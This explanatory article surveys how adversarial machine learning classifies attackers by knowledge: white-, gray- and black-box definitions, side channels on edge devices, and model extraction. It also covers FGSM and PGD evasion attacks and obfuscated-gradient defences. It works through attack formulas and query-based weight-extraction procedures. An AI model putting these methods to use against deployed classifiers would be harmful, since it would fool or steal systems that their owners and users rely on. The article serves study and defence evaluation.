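# White-box, gray-box and black-box attacks on AI models, and partial access through hacked edge devices and side channels

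## Why does it matter what an attacker knows about a model?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and defences against them. Researchers classify the attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. This knowledge matters because an attacker who can read a model can fool it with a short calculation, while fooling a hidden model may take hundreds of queries or never succeed.

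Attackers can also move from black-box towards white-box access. Many models run on edge devices, meaning hardware outside the data centre such as phones, cameras and vehicle computers. Developers compress models and ship them to smartphones, where reverse engineering can expose the internals, as Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues noted in *SoK* (2016). An attacker may also learn about a model without opening the device by measuring side channels, which are unintended signals of a computation, such as its power use, emissions, timing or memory behaviour.

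### A model as a function

A trained model is a function. Papernot and colleagues write it as h_θ(x), where x is the input, a list of numbers called features, and θ is the parameters set by training. Most of a neural network's parameters are weights, which multiply its inputs and intermediate results. The architecture is the form of the function, meaning the number of layers and the operation each one performs. Someone who knows only the architecture knows the function's formula but not the values of its parameters.

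An image classifier takes pixel values as features and computes a score, usually a probability, for each class. The class with the highest score is the label. Some services return the scores and others return only the label, which makes a large difference to an attacker.

The gradient is a list with one number for each input, giving the rate at which the score changes when that input rises slightly and the others stay fixed. Anyone who has the architecture and the weights can calculate it with little compute, using the same procedure that training uses. An attacker can use it to work out which way to change every pixel. An attacker without the weights has to estimate the gradient from queries or use one computed on another model.

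### What attackers want and what they have

An evasion attack changes an input so that a deployed model gives a wrong output. The altered input is an adversarial example if the change is slight and deliberate. Model extraction means recovering a model's architecture, weights or behaviour without permission. Attacks on private data target the training set. In membership inference, the attacker tries to find out whether a particular record was in it, and in reconstruction, the attacker tries to recover the records themselves. These definitions broadly follow *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

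Achieving one attack goal can help with others. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) describes extraction as a step toward evasion and attacks on training data, because both are easier once the attacker has a copy of the model to study.

Not every attacker needs detailed knowledge of the model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a case in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images rather than computing gradients.

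A threat model describes what an attacker wants and has to work with. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, divide it into goals, knowledge and capabilities, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds computing effort. An attack's success rate means very little without a threat model. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, success rates are not directly comparable when the threat models or objectives differ.

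An attacker's knowledge is what they know about the model, their access is what they can observe, and their capability is what they can change. For example, someone attacking a traffic camera may know which public architecture it uses, be able to watch the labels on its display, and be able to put a sticker on a road sign. The literature does not always separate the three. The NIST taxonomy, for instance, counts query access as one of six capabilities, alongside control over training data, test inputs, labels, source code and the model itself. The distinction is still useful because an attacker with access tends to learn more about the model over time.

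Researchers usually limit an evasion attacker's capability with a budget, written ε. In its most common form, the attacker may not change any single input by more than ε. A change this small is assumed to leave the true class the same, so a new label must be a mistake. Carlini and colleagues concede that this is a narrow picture of real attackers, but defend it as a precise one that researchers can test against.

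*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about how much access outsiders have in practice. Only 4.1% reported that third parties could reach both the model and its inputs, the combination that white-box evasion needs. The share rose to 34.6% when access to the model was not required. These percentages are rough because the sample came from social media, online communities and personal contacts. They also cover only the access that companies knowingly give, which excludes access gained through a hijacked camera or a probe on a power line. Grosse and colleagues caution that the real attack surface may be larger.

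Defenders should not rely on attackers being ignorant of the model. Carlini and colleagues invoke Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that says to assume the adversary knows how the system works and to keep secret only something small, like a key. They say the secret should be easy for its owner to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system. Model weights do badly on both requirements, because replacing them means training again and the weights of simple models can be extracted with very few queries.

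### Copies and how to measure them

An attacker who cannot inspect the target model can prepare attacks on a stand-in, called a surrogate model. This works because adversarial examples made on one model tend to fool others, a property called transferability.

A copy's fidelity is the share of inputs on which it gives the same output as the target model. Accuracy compares outputs with the truth instead. If the target mislabels a cat as a dog, a faithful copy does too. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) argue in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* that an attacker preparing evasion should care about fidelity, because adversarial examples that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the target too.

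Accuracy under attack is the share of adversarial examples that the target model still classifies correctly, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

### One classifier at every level of knowledge

A simple classifier shows how each piece of knowledge helps an attacker. It has three inputs with weights (2, −1, 0.5), and its score is the sum of each input times its weight. The label is positive if the score is above 0 and negative if it is below. For the input (1, 1, 1), the score is 2 − 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. The attacker wants a negative label and may change each input by at most ε.

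| What the attacker has | Change to the three inputs | Fall in score | ε needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | down, up, down | 3.5ε | above 0.43 |
| Scores, four queries | down, up, down | 3.5ε | above 0.43 |
| Labels, about thirty queries | down, up, down | 3.5ε | above 0.43 |
| Signs of the weights | down, up, down | 3.5ε | above 0.43 |
| First two weights | down, up, none | 3ε | above 0.5 |
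| Surrogate with one wrong sign | down, up, up | 2.5ε | above 0.6 |

An attacker who knows **all the weights** lowers every input with a positive weight by ε and raises every input with a negative weight by ε. The score falls by (2 + 1 + 0.5)ε = 3.5ε, so the label flips once ε exceeds 1.5/3.5, or about 0.43. At ε = 0.45 the input becomes (0.55, 1.45, 0.55) and the score −0.075. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) showed that this method produces the largest possible shift in a linear model's score for a given ε, which is ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

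**If the attacker sees only scores**, they can submit (0, 0, 0) to get any constant that the model adds to its score, here 0. The inputs (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) then return the weights, 2, −1 and 0.5. If the service reports a probability p instead of the raw score, as logistic regression does, the attacker first computes log(p/(1 − p)). Tramèr and colleagues gave the general rule that d + 1 queries are enough for d inputs, and tested extraction on models they had trained themselves on Amazon's machine-learning service. They extracted one logistic regression model with 650 queries in 70 seconds.

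This attacker is not quite an outsider, because the calculation only works for someone who knows that the model is linear. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists a known architecture among the requirements for these equation-solving attacks and reports that they take one to four queries per parameter.

An attacker who sees only labels can start from (1, 1, 1) and move one input at a time until the label flips. The label flips after a drop of 0.75 in the first input, a rise of 1.5 in the second or a drop of 3 in the third. The budget does not apply to these moves because they are test queries. The size of each weight is inversely proportional to the distance, so the sizes of the weights are in the ratio 2 to 1 to 0.5. Their overall scale stays unknown, but the label does not depend on it. About ten queries per input locate each flip to within a thousandth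 of the range searched. The gap between label and score access is wider for larger models, where Tramèr and colleagues needed up to 100 times more queries with labels than with scores.

An attacker who knows only that the signs of the weights are plus, minus, plus makes exactly the same change as one who knows everything. Knowing the sizes of the weights would let the attacker work out in advance whether ε is large enough to flip the label, but it would not improve the attack. How much a wrong sign weakens the attack depends on which weight it belongs to. If the attacker has the third sign wrong, the score still drops by 2.5ε, but if the first is wrong, the score rises by 0.5ε and the label never flips.

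An attacker who knows only the first two weights leaves the third input alone, gets a fall of 3ε and needs ε above 0.5. One who knows only the last two weights needs ε above 1, so which weights leak matters as much as how many. An attacker who knows all three weights but can alter only the first two inputs also needs ε above 0.5, so a limit on capability can have the same effect as a limit on knowledge. Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, studied attackers who can alter only some of the inputs. They found that when the budget applies to each input separately, success depends on ε times the share of input dimensions the attacker can alter, so an attacker limited to half the dimensions needs roughly double the ε.

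Suppose the attacker has trained a surrogate, or stand-in for the target, on similar data and obtained the weights (1.6, −1.2, −0.1). Like the target, the surrogate labels (1, 1, 1) positive, but its third weight has the wrong sign. An adversarial example made on the surrogate with ε = 0.2 flips the surrogate's label but leaves the target's score at 1.0, which is still positive. With ε above 0.6, the example also flips the target's label, which is called transferring.

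### From three inputs to 150,528

With only three inputs, an attacker who knows nothing about the model can guess which way to change each one and will hit the best combination one time in eight. Guessing works far less well on a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, which has 150,528 inputs, three for each pixel. Suppose that a linear classifier has that many weights, all of the same size m. An attacker who knows their signs can change every input by ε in the right direction, which shifts the score by 150,528 × εm. If the attacker guesses the directions, the changes mostly cancel out, and their typical effect grows only with the square root of the number of inputs, to about 388 × εm. Knowing the signs therefore makes the shift about 388 times larger. An attacker who knew only a tenth of the signs and left the other inputs alone would still shift the score about 39 times as far as one who guessed.

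Goodfellow and colleagues also pointed out that many tiny changes to an input can add up to a large change in the model's output if they all push it in the same direction. They trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, with an error rate of 1.6%. With ε = 0.25 and pixel values between 0 and 1, the sign attack raised the error rate to 99%.

Deep networks are not linear. Their gradients change from one input to the next, a complication the example leaves out, so no single list of directions works for all images. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that such networks are still close enough to linear over short distances for the same attack to work. In their tests, a neural network misclassified 89.4% of the adversarial examples at ε = 0.25. Their explanation is not settled. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence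 and Targeted Control*, confirmed that adversarial examples get easier to make as the number of inputs grows, but left open whether the cause is the geometry of high-dimensional data or the design of the networks.

The signs of a model's gradient are enough for an attack, even when they are noisy, according to *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks* (2019). In a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights, so the two have the same signs. In a deep network, the signs of the weights do not directly give the signs of the gradient, so the attack in *DeepSteal* (2021) uses bits of the weights leaked from memory to train a surrogate model. The top bit of a weight shows whether it is positive or negative, and the surrogate's weights must stay within the ranges that the leaked bits allow.

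The move to deep networks hampers extraction most. Different weights can produce identical behaviour, for example when the weights going into a neuron are doubled and those coming out are halved, so outputs alone cannot determine the weights exactly. Training a copy is also imperfect. Even with all the training data and training settings, the copies in a study cited in *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) reached at most 93.4% fidelity. Jagielski and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, a two-layer network can respond to so small a part of the input space that extracting it would take on the order of 10²⁴ queries, even with a width of only 30 neurons and 8-bit inputs. Ordinary networks are easier to extract, and the same researchers recovered the weights of two-layer networks from queries, given very precise outputs. Their worst-case proof applies only to an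 attacker who sees nothing except inputs and outputs. As they point out, Batina and colleagues had already used other information by measuring the power use of a microprocessor while it ran a network.

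## How are white-box, gray-box and black-box settings defined?

An attacker who measures a chip's power use sees more than inputs and outputs but does not have the whole model. Researchers usually call this attacker gray-box, but the term covers very different attackers, and they disagree about where gray-box starts and ends. Where they draw the boundaries determines, for example, whether someone who copies a model off a phone counts as a white-box attacker.

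### The NIST definitions

In the NIST taxonomy of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues define a white-box attacker as one with full knowledge of the machine-learning system, including its training data, architecture, hyperparameters (the settings a developer chooses before training) and any defences. They acknowledge that these are very strong assumptions, but justify them as a way to test a system against the worst attacker it could face.

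A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the model. They may be able to query it but have no other information about how the developer trained it. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical kind, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have.

Gray-box attackers know more than black-box attackers but less than white-box attackers. They might know the model's architecture but not its weights, or know both but not the training data. They may also have data with the same distribution as the training data, and may know the feature representation, which is how the system turns a raw object such as a program file into a list of numbers.

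By these definitions, someone who copies a complete model off a phone is a gray-box attacker, because they don't have the training data. That label is misleading for evasion, because this attacker can compute exact gradients without the training data. The strict definition of white-box doesn't work for membership inference, because an attacker who already has the training data has nothing left to infer.

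### Where the labels come from

Papernot and colleagues used different definitions in 2016, when they split attacks on deployed models into two classes. A white-box attacker has some information about the model or its training data, such as the architecture, the weights, or a summary of the data. A black-box attacker has no knowledge of the model and relies on past inputs, general information about the setting, or queries. By these definitions, someone who knows only how many layers a network has is a white-box attacker. The paper applies the definitions inconsistently, since its overview of published attacks lists some attackers with access to the training data as black-box.

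Another line of work broke the attacker's knowledge into components. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) listed five, including the training set, the feature representation and the learning algorithm. It noted that researchers often assumed the attacker knew at least the algorithm and the features, so the practice of assuming that the attacker knows the architecture is an old one.

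Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field, use four components: the training data D, the features X, the learning algorithm f and the trained parameters w. A hat over a letter means that the attacker has only a substitute for that component. They distinguish these settings:

- Perfect knowledge, or white-box: (D, X, f, w).
- Limited knowledge with surrogate data: (D̂, X, f, ŵ). The attacker collects similar data and trains the same kind of model on it, which gives substitute parameters.
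- Limited knowledge with a surrogate learner: (D̂, X, f̂, ŵ). The attacker trains a different kind of model as well.
- Zero knowledge, or black-box: (D̂, X̂, f̂, ŵ).

They call the gray-box setting "limited knowledge". The surrogate-learner setting also includes attackers who know the algorithm but find it too hard to optimise against, so it partly describes the attacker's choice of method.

Biggio and Roli give the zero-knowledge attacker an estimate, marked with a hat, of every part of the system, because even a black-box attack starts from some idea of the data and the features. Anyone attacking an image classifier knows that its inputs are pixels. If the classifier tells animals apart, its developer must have trained it on pictures of animals. An attacker facing a malware detector has to find out whether the detector inspects a program's code or runs the program and watches what it does.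 Inserting code that never runs has no effect on the second kind of detector.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in the technical report *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, introduced the framework that the NIST taxonomy credits for classifying gray-box attacks. FAIL stands for its four dimensions:

- **Features**: which features the attacker can read.
- **Algorithm**: what the attacker knows about the learning algorithm and its parameters.
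- **Instances**: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- **Leverage**: which features the attacker can change.

Suciu and colleagues give the example of a commercial malware detector. Its architecture may be public, while its training data comes from customers' computers and is private. Some of its features are easy to guess, such as the system calls a program makes, and others are secret, such as a reputation score for each file. An attacker facing this product fits neither the white-box nor the black-box setting. They also point out that security companies tend to hide features rather than algorithms, whereas earlier research on transferability had mostly varied the algorithm.

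They use the terms black-box, gray-box and white-box only for the algorithm dimension, which is one of the four. Leverage is a capability rather than a kind of knowledge. In the previous section's three-input classifier, the attacker who knew every weight but could alter only two inputs had full knowledge and partial leverage. Features the attacker cannot change may also cancel out the effect of those they can.

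Suciu and colleagues also use the framework to audit papers. For each dimension, they ask whether a paper states the attacker's limits and whether it tests the attack under them. They applied these questions to a white-box evasion attack by Carlini and Wagner. The paper states what the attacker must know about the model and tests a case in which the attacker does not know the parameters. It does not discuss knowledge of the features. The training data is irrelevant because the attack never uses it. They also found two papers on "black-box" attacks that make different assumptions. The attacker knows the full feature representation in one paper but only the raw data in the other.

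### The formal version

*SoK: Let the Privacy Games Begin!* (Salem, Cherubin and colleagues, 2022) defines the settings mathematically, using the idea from cryptography of a game in which a challenger runs the system and an attacker tries to guess a secret. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey paper in computer security.

In the membership inference game, the challenger draws a training set at random and flips a coin. On one result, the challenger picks a record from the training set, and on the other, a fresh record from the same source. The challenger then trains a model with parameters θ, and the attacker, who sees the record, guesses how the coin fell. The settings differ in what else the attacker gets:

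- In the white-box setting, the attacker receives θ.
- In the black-box setting, the attacker can call an oracle O, a procedure that takes an input x and returns the model's output θ(x).
- With labels only and a limit of N queries, the oracle returns the class with the highest score for the first N calls and nothing after that.

A gray-box attacker has more than query access to the model but less than full knowledge of its parameters θ. Salem and colleagues mention that the attacker might know the architecture, some of the hyperparameters, or the public model that the developer started from.

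This definition of white-box does not require the attacker to have the training data, so it avoids the contradiction in the strict definition. It also separates access to the model from background knowledge. In the main example of the game, the attacker knows the training algorithm, the size of the training set and the distribution of the data. An attacker could know all of that and still be black-box, provided that they can access the model only through the oracle.

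The formal definition lets us prove that the white-box attacker is at least as strong as the black-box one. An attacker who has θ can compute θ(x) for any x and so simulate the oracle. Every black-box attack therefore also works in the white-box setting, without the limit of N queries. The proof assumes that the oracle's answers depend only on θ and x. However, the challenger can also program the oracle to alter its answers, for instance by rounding the scores. An attacker who steals θ without learning about the rounding cannot reproduce exactly what the deployed system returns.

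Games can also be used to measure how much access helps an attacker. An attacker's advantage is (p − G)/(1 − G), where p is the probability of a correct guess and G is that probability without any access to the model. For a fair coin, G is 0.5. If an attacker guesses correctly 60% of the time with the oracle and 75% of the time with the weights, the advantage is 0.2 with the oracle and 0.5 with the weights, so the weights add 0.3.

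Side channels fit into the same notation if the oracle returns both the output θ(x) and a trace ℓ(θ, x), such as a recording of the chip's power use while it processed x. Cryptographers call this gray-box access, meaning black-box access plus side-channel leakage. In their usage, a white-box attacker controls the machine that runs the program and can read its memory. These labels classify attackers by what they can observe, whereas most machine-learning definitions classify them by what they know. For example, a person who has attached a probe to a camera but has not yet analysed any traces is already a gray-box attacker to a cryptographer. Under the NIST definitions, that person is a black-box attacker until they work out something about the model.

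### Where the definitions conflict

Definitions conflict most sharply over queries. In *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) classify attacks that query the target as gray-box and reserve black-box for transfer attacks, which use a surrogate model and don't query the target. They acknowledge that this departs from tradition, but argue that a query extracts information from the target, so an attacker who can make queries has some information about it. The argument has merit, but it puts an attacker who uses only a public interface in the same category as one who has half the weights.

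*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) defines black-box attackers as those without direct access to the model's parameters, even if they know something about its architecture, training data and training process.

Researchers who test defences sometimes also use gray-box for an attacker who knows the model's architecture and weights but not the defence that protects it. This fits the NIST definitions, under which a white-box attacker would know the defence too. A good result against such a gray-box attacker is weak evidence of security by itself, because Kerckhoffs' principle holds that security should not depend on keeping the defence secret.

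The table applies the published definitions to six attackers.

| What the attacker has | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Vassilev and colleagues; Salem and colleagues; Suya and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues | – |
| Data like the training data, no access to the model | Suya and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues | – |
| Architecture without weights | Suya and colleagues | Vassilev and colleagues; Salem and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues |
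| Architecture and weights, no training data | – | Vassilev and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Papernot and colleagues; Salem and colleagues |
| Architecture and weights, defence unknown | – | Some papers on defences | Papernot and colleagues; Salem and colleagues |
| Queries and side-channel traces | – | Cryptographers | – |

The third row is the hardest to apply to side channels, because they often reveal the model's architecture. Depending on the paper, a black-box attacker who learns the architecture is reclassified as gray-box or white-box, or is still considered black-box.

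### A finer classification of black-box attacks

Suya and colleagues proposed a way out for black-box attacks on image classifiers. They surveyed 164 attacks and sorted them by four properties of the attacker's situation:

- **Query access**: whether the attacker can query the target before sending the final adversarial input.
- **Output detail**: whether the target returns only a label, scores for the top few classes, or scores for all classes.
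- **Quality of the attacker's data**: whether its distribution overlaps with that of the target's training data completely, partly or not at all.
- **Quantity of that data**: whether there is enough to train a useful model.

An attacker with no data can still download a public pretrained model whose training data is much like the target's. In that case, Suya and colleagues record the attacker's data quantity as zero and judge data quality by the public model's training data.

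The properties combine into a grid of 24 settings, and the survey found no published attack in 12 of them. The gaps include realistic cases. Attackers can usually gather plenty of images that somewhat resemble the target's training data, yet no surveyed attack assumed a large amount of partly overlapping data. Many commercial services return the top few scores, but only one attack was designed for such targets.

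The paper tried to fill that last gap by adapting Square, a strong attack designed for targets that return every score. With 100,000 queries and access to only the top score, the adapted version clearly beat the one existing attack for this setting, but it still did worse than an attack that uses labels alone. In principle, this should never happen, because an attacker who sees a label and its score can ignore the score. The result reflects how much work researchers have put into each setting, which is a reason for caution when comparing attackers by how well published attacks perform.

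Similarly, some authors give their new attack more knowledge than the older attack they compare it with, which can make the comparison misleading. Suya and colleagues let one such older attack use surrogate models too, and their results overturned the claim that the newer attack was better.

The number of queries an attacker can make also varies. A cloud service can charge for queries or limit their rate. The survey's clearest case of unlimited queries is a model that runs on the attacker's own machine inside a trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area meant to keep code and data, including the model's parameters, secret from the rest of the machine.

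### An access ladder for edge devices

The grid leaves out hardware, where edge devices differ most from cloud services. *Survey of Attacks and Defenses on Edge-Deployed Neural Networks* (Isakov, Gadepally and colleagues, 2019) ranks attackers by how deeply they can access a device.

| Level of access | What the attacker can use | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary interface | The device's sensors, network connection and outputs | No physical contact |
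| Software side channel | Response times, network traffic, traces left in memory caches | No physical contact; easy to automate |
| Physical side channel | Power use, electromagnetic emissions, vibration | Being close to the device |
| Circuit-board probing | Signals on the wires between chips, including memory traffic | Access to the board, but not to the inside of any chip |
| Opening the chip | Signals and stored data inside the chip | A specialised laboratory, and often several devices |

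Each higher level of access takes more resources. Chip-opening attacks include removing the package, placing tiny probes on the circuits and reading memory with an electron microscope, and they often destroy the device. Isakov and colleagues define circuit-board attacks as leaving no evidence of tampering. In these attacks, the attacker can send signals over the board's wires as well as read them, for instance to feed inputs straight to the chip and bypass software that restricts queries.

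The levels overlap somewhat. The survey classes power analysis as a physical side channel, but says that one form, differential power analysis, may require opening the chip's package first.

The levels rank attackers by access, and two attackers at the same level can know very different amounts about a model. Suppose an attacker can probe the circuit boards of two cameras. One camera keeps its model unencrypted in memory, so the attacker can obtain the whole model by recording the memory traffic during one run. The other encrypts its memory, so the same probe yields only the pattern of reads and writes, which may reveal the architecture but not the weights.

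The ladder leaves out a common route. An attacker who remotely takes over a phone's operating system can copy the model file. That attacker needs none of the equipment on the upper levels and may still get everything stored on the device.

### One record for three attackers

Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, replace the single label with a longer description of the attacker. It includes:

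- the attacker's role, such as data provider or client;
- whether the attacker adapts to the system;
- the detail of the model's outputs;
- the number of queries, which is none, one, a fixed number or unlimited;
- how far the attacker's data overlaps with the training data.

It is less suited to edge devices for two reasons. It still classifies knowledge of the model only as no access, black-box, gray-box or white-box, so an attacker who knows the architecture is put in the same category as one who has most of the weights. Also, none of its eight roles describes an outsider using a probe outside the device's case.

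Listing the architecture and the weights separately in the record, and adding the level of access, solves both problems. The table shows this record for three hypothetical attackers who each want to fool an image classifier. One is a paying customer of a cloud service, one holds an electromagnetic probe near a security camera, and one has taken over a phone.

| | Cloud customer | Camera eavesdropper | Phone hijacker |
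|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary interface | Physical side channel | Control of the operating system |
| Architecture | Unknown | Types and sizes of layers | Known |
| Weights | Unknown | Unknown | Known |
| Training data | Similar public images | None | None |
| Defence | Unknown | Unknown | The part that runs on the phone |
| Output detail | Top five scores | Label | All scores |
| Query budget | 10,000 | 200 | Unlimited |
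| Label under Papernot and colleagues | Black-box | White-box | White-box |
| Label under Vassilev and colleagues | Black-box | Gray-box | Gray-box |
| Label under Salem and colleagues | Black-box | Gray-box | White-box |
| Label under Zhang and colleagues | Gray-box | Gray-box | Gray-box |

The four sets of definitions label the same three attackers in four different ways. The last set gives all three the same label, although the hijacker can compute exact gradients and the other two cannot.

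A record describes an attacker at one moment, so it changes after a successful attack. Duddu and colleagues tested how knowledge from one attack helps another. Their attacker tried to infer whether a certain group made up 45% or 55% of the faces in a training set, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The attacker was right 55% of the time using models trained independently of the target, and 91.5% of the time using copies extracted from the target through queries, even though the copies had a different architecture. Copies with the target's architecture reached 93%, but this difference was well within the variation between runs. In this case, knowing the architecture added little once the attacker had a good copy of the model's behaviour.

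### Why the labels give only a partial order

The labels clearly rank attackers by strength only at the extremes. An attacker who knows everything about a system can do whatever any other attacker can, and one who knows nothing can do nothing that the others can't. Between these extremes, an attacker who has at least as much as another in every row of the record is at least as strong, because they can ignore whatever is extra. If each has something the other lacks, the records alone don't show which is stronger. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order.

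If all three attackers in the table targeted the same model, the phone hijacker would be at least as strong as the camera eavesdropper, because the hijacker has at least as much in every row that describes knowledge, outputs or queries. The cloud customer and the eavesdropper could not be ranked, because the eavesdropper knows the architecture while the customer has scores, similar images and fifty times as many queries. Under the NIST definitions, the eavesdropper is gray-box and the customer is black-box, but the eavesdropper is not necessarily more dangerous.

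Strictly speaking, the customer and the hijacker cannot be ranked either, because the customer has similar images that the hijacker lacks. This makes no difference for evasion, since the hijacker can work directly from the weights, but it could matter for membership inference. Salem and colleagues point out that most membership inference attacks assume the attacker has data distributed like the training data, for example to train comparison models.

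Two gray-box attackers are even less likely to be directly comparable. A simplified record of what an attacker knows might have only three rows, for the model, the training data and the defence. The attacker knows nothing about the model, its architecture, or its architecture and weights, either has the training data or does not, and either knows the defence or does not. This gives 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible attackers. The one who knows everything is white-box in the strict sense, the one who knows nothing is black-box, and the other ten are gray-box. Those ten form 45 pairs, and in 24 of them each attacker has something the other lacks. For example, one attacker may have worked out the architecture from a power trace, while the other is a former employee who kept the training data but never saw the model. Which of them is more dangerous depends on the model and on what they want from it.

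## What can an attacker do with full knowledge?

An attacker with full knowledge of an image classifier can calculate how each pixel affects the output and change all the pixels at once. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, defines the task as finding the change δ, no larger than the budget ε, that moves the model's output furthest from its original value. The attacker uses the gradient to choose the direction of the search. One step is enough against the linear classifier in the first section, but deep networks often require many.

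### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce a loss, L(θ, x, y), which is small when a model with parameters θ gives the input x its true label y and large when it does not. An attacker does the reverse, leaving the weights alone and adjusting the input to increase the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

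Here ∇ₓL is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. The attacker runs the model on the image, works backwards through the layers to get the gradient, and keeps only the sign of each entry. They then raise every pixel with a positive entry by ε and lower every pixel with a negative entry by ε. This takes about as much computation as one training step on one image.

Goodfellow and colleagues, who introduced the method, used it to change the label that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, gave a photograph. They set ε to 0.007, about the smallest difference an 8-bit image can record. With ε = 0.1, they also raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15% on a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour pictures in ten classes. The network gave its wrong answers an average probability of 96.6%, so checking for low confidence would not have caught the attack.

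FGSM would be the best possible attack if the loss rose linearly up to the edge of the budget. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption and found it false. The original image and its adversarial version lay on different linear pieces of the network's function, and the network was less linear in the FGSM direction than in a random one. This counts against Goodfellow and colleagues' explanation of why adversarial examples exist. It also means that a gradient computed at the original image can become inaccurate before the change reaches ε.

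### Many steps: projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent (PGD) solves this problem by taking small steps and recomputing the gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y)))

The step size is α. If a step takes a pixel more than ε from its original value, the clip function moves it back to the edge of the allowed range, which is the "projection" in the name.

A model with a single input shows why the steps matter. Suppose that changing the input by δ gives the true label a score of 0.2 − δ + δ², and the label flips when the score drops below 0. Let ε be 1. The score initially falls as δ rises, so FGSM jumps straight to δ = 1, where the score is 0.2 again and the attack fails. PGD with steps of 0.25 reaches a score of 0.0125 at δ = 0.25 and −0.05 at δ = 0.5, which flips the label.

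The step size can decide the result. With steps of 0.01, PGD needs 28 steps to flip the label, so an attacker who stopped after ten would wrongly conclude that the model was safe. With steps of 1, PGD jumps back and forth between 0 and 1 forever. The perturbation limit, ε, determines whether a successful attack exists at all. If ε were 0.3, the clip function would stop the second 0.25 step at 0.3, where the score is −0.01 and the label still flips. If ε were below about 0.27, no attack could succeed.

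A limit on pixel changes can also be too loose to be meaningful. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by more than half its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label correctly.

The loss of a deep network has many separate peaks within the allowed range, and PGD climbs the nearest one. The attacker can therefore restart from several random points within the range and keep the best result. Mądry and colleagues measured how the number of steps and restarts affected attacks on a handwritten-digit classifier that they had trained to resist them. The attacks used ε = 0.3 and a step size of 0.01, so a pixel needed 30 steps to move from its original value to the limit.

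| Attack | Steps | Restarts | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 98.8% |
| FGSM | 1 | – | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The strongest attack lowered the network's accuracy by 9.5 percentage points, about three times as much as FGSM did. On CIFAR-10, with ε at 8 on a pixel scale of 0 to 255, the accuracy of a similarly trained network fell from 87.3% to 56.1% under FGSM and to 45.8% under 20 steps of PGD.

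Mądry and colleagues also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several images. The peaks it found in the loss were far apart but about equally high. They therefore conjectured that no attack based on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. They could not rule out a rare, much higher peak that PGD had missed.

Their method, adversarial training, uses PGD at each training step to find adversarial examples for the current weights, then updates the weights to classify those examples correctly. This works only if the attack is strong. When Mądry and colleagues instead trained networks with FGSM at large values of ε, the networks learned to classify FGSM's examples correctly but had no resistance to PGD.

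### Why full knowledge includes the defence

Many defences process an image before passing it to the classifier. If the processing step is g and the classifier is f, the deployed system computes f(g(x)). An attacker who knows f but not g searches for weaknesses in f rather than in the deployed system, and g may erase the changes they make to the image.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) assumes that a white-box attacker knows the defence as well as the model's architecture and weights. If the defence uses random numbers, the attacker knows how the system draws them but not which ones will come up. An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs after the defence is complete, using knowledge of how it works and limited only by the threat model. If the defender then changes the defence, testing it requires a new attack.

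Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that had been presented as robust to white-box attacks, but without a mathematical proof. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, meaning that they made the gradient useless to an attacker but did not remove the adversarial examples. A gradient can become useless because a function has jumps, the system behaves randomly, or a long chain of computation shrinks or inflates the gradient.

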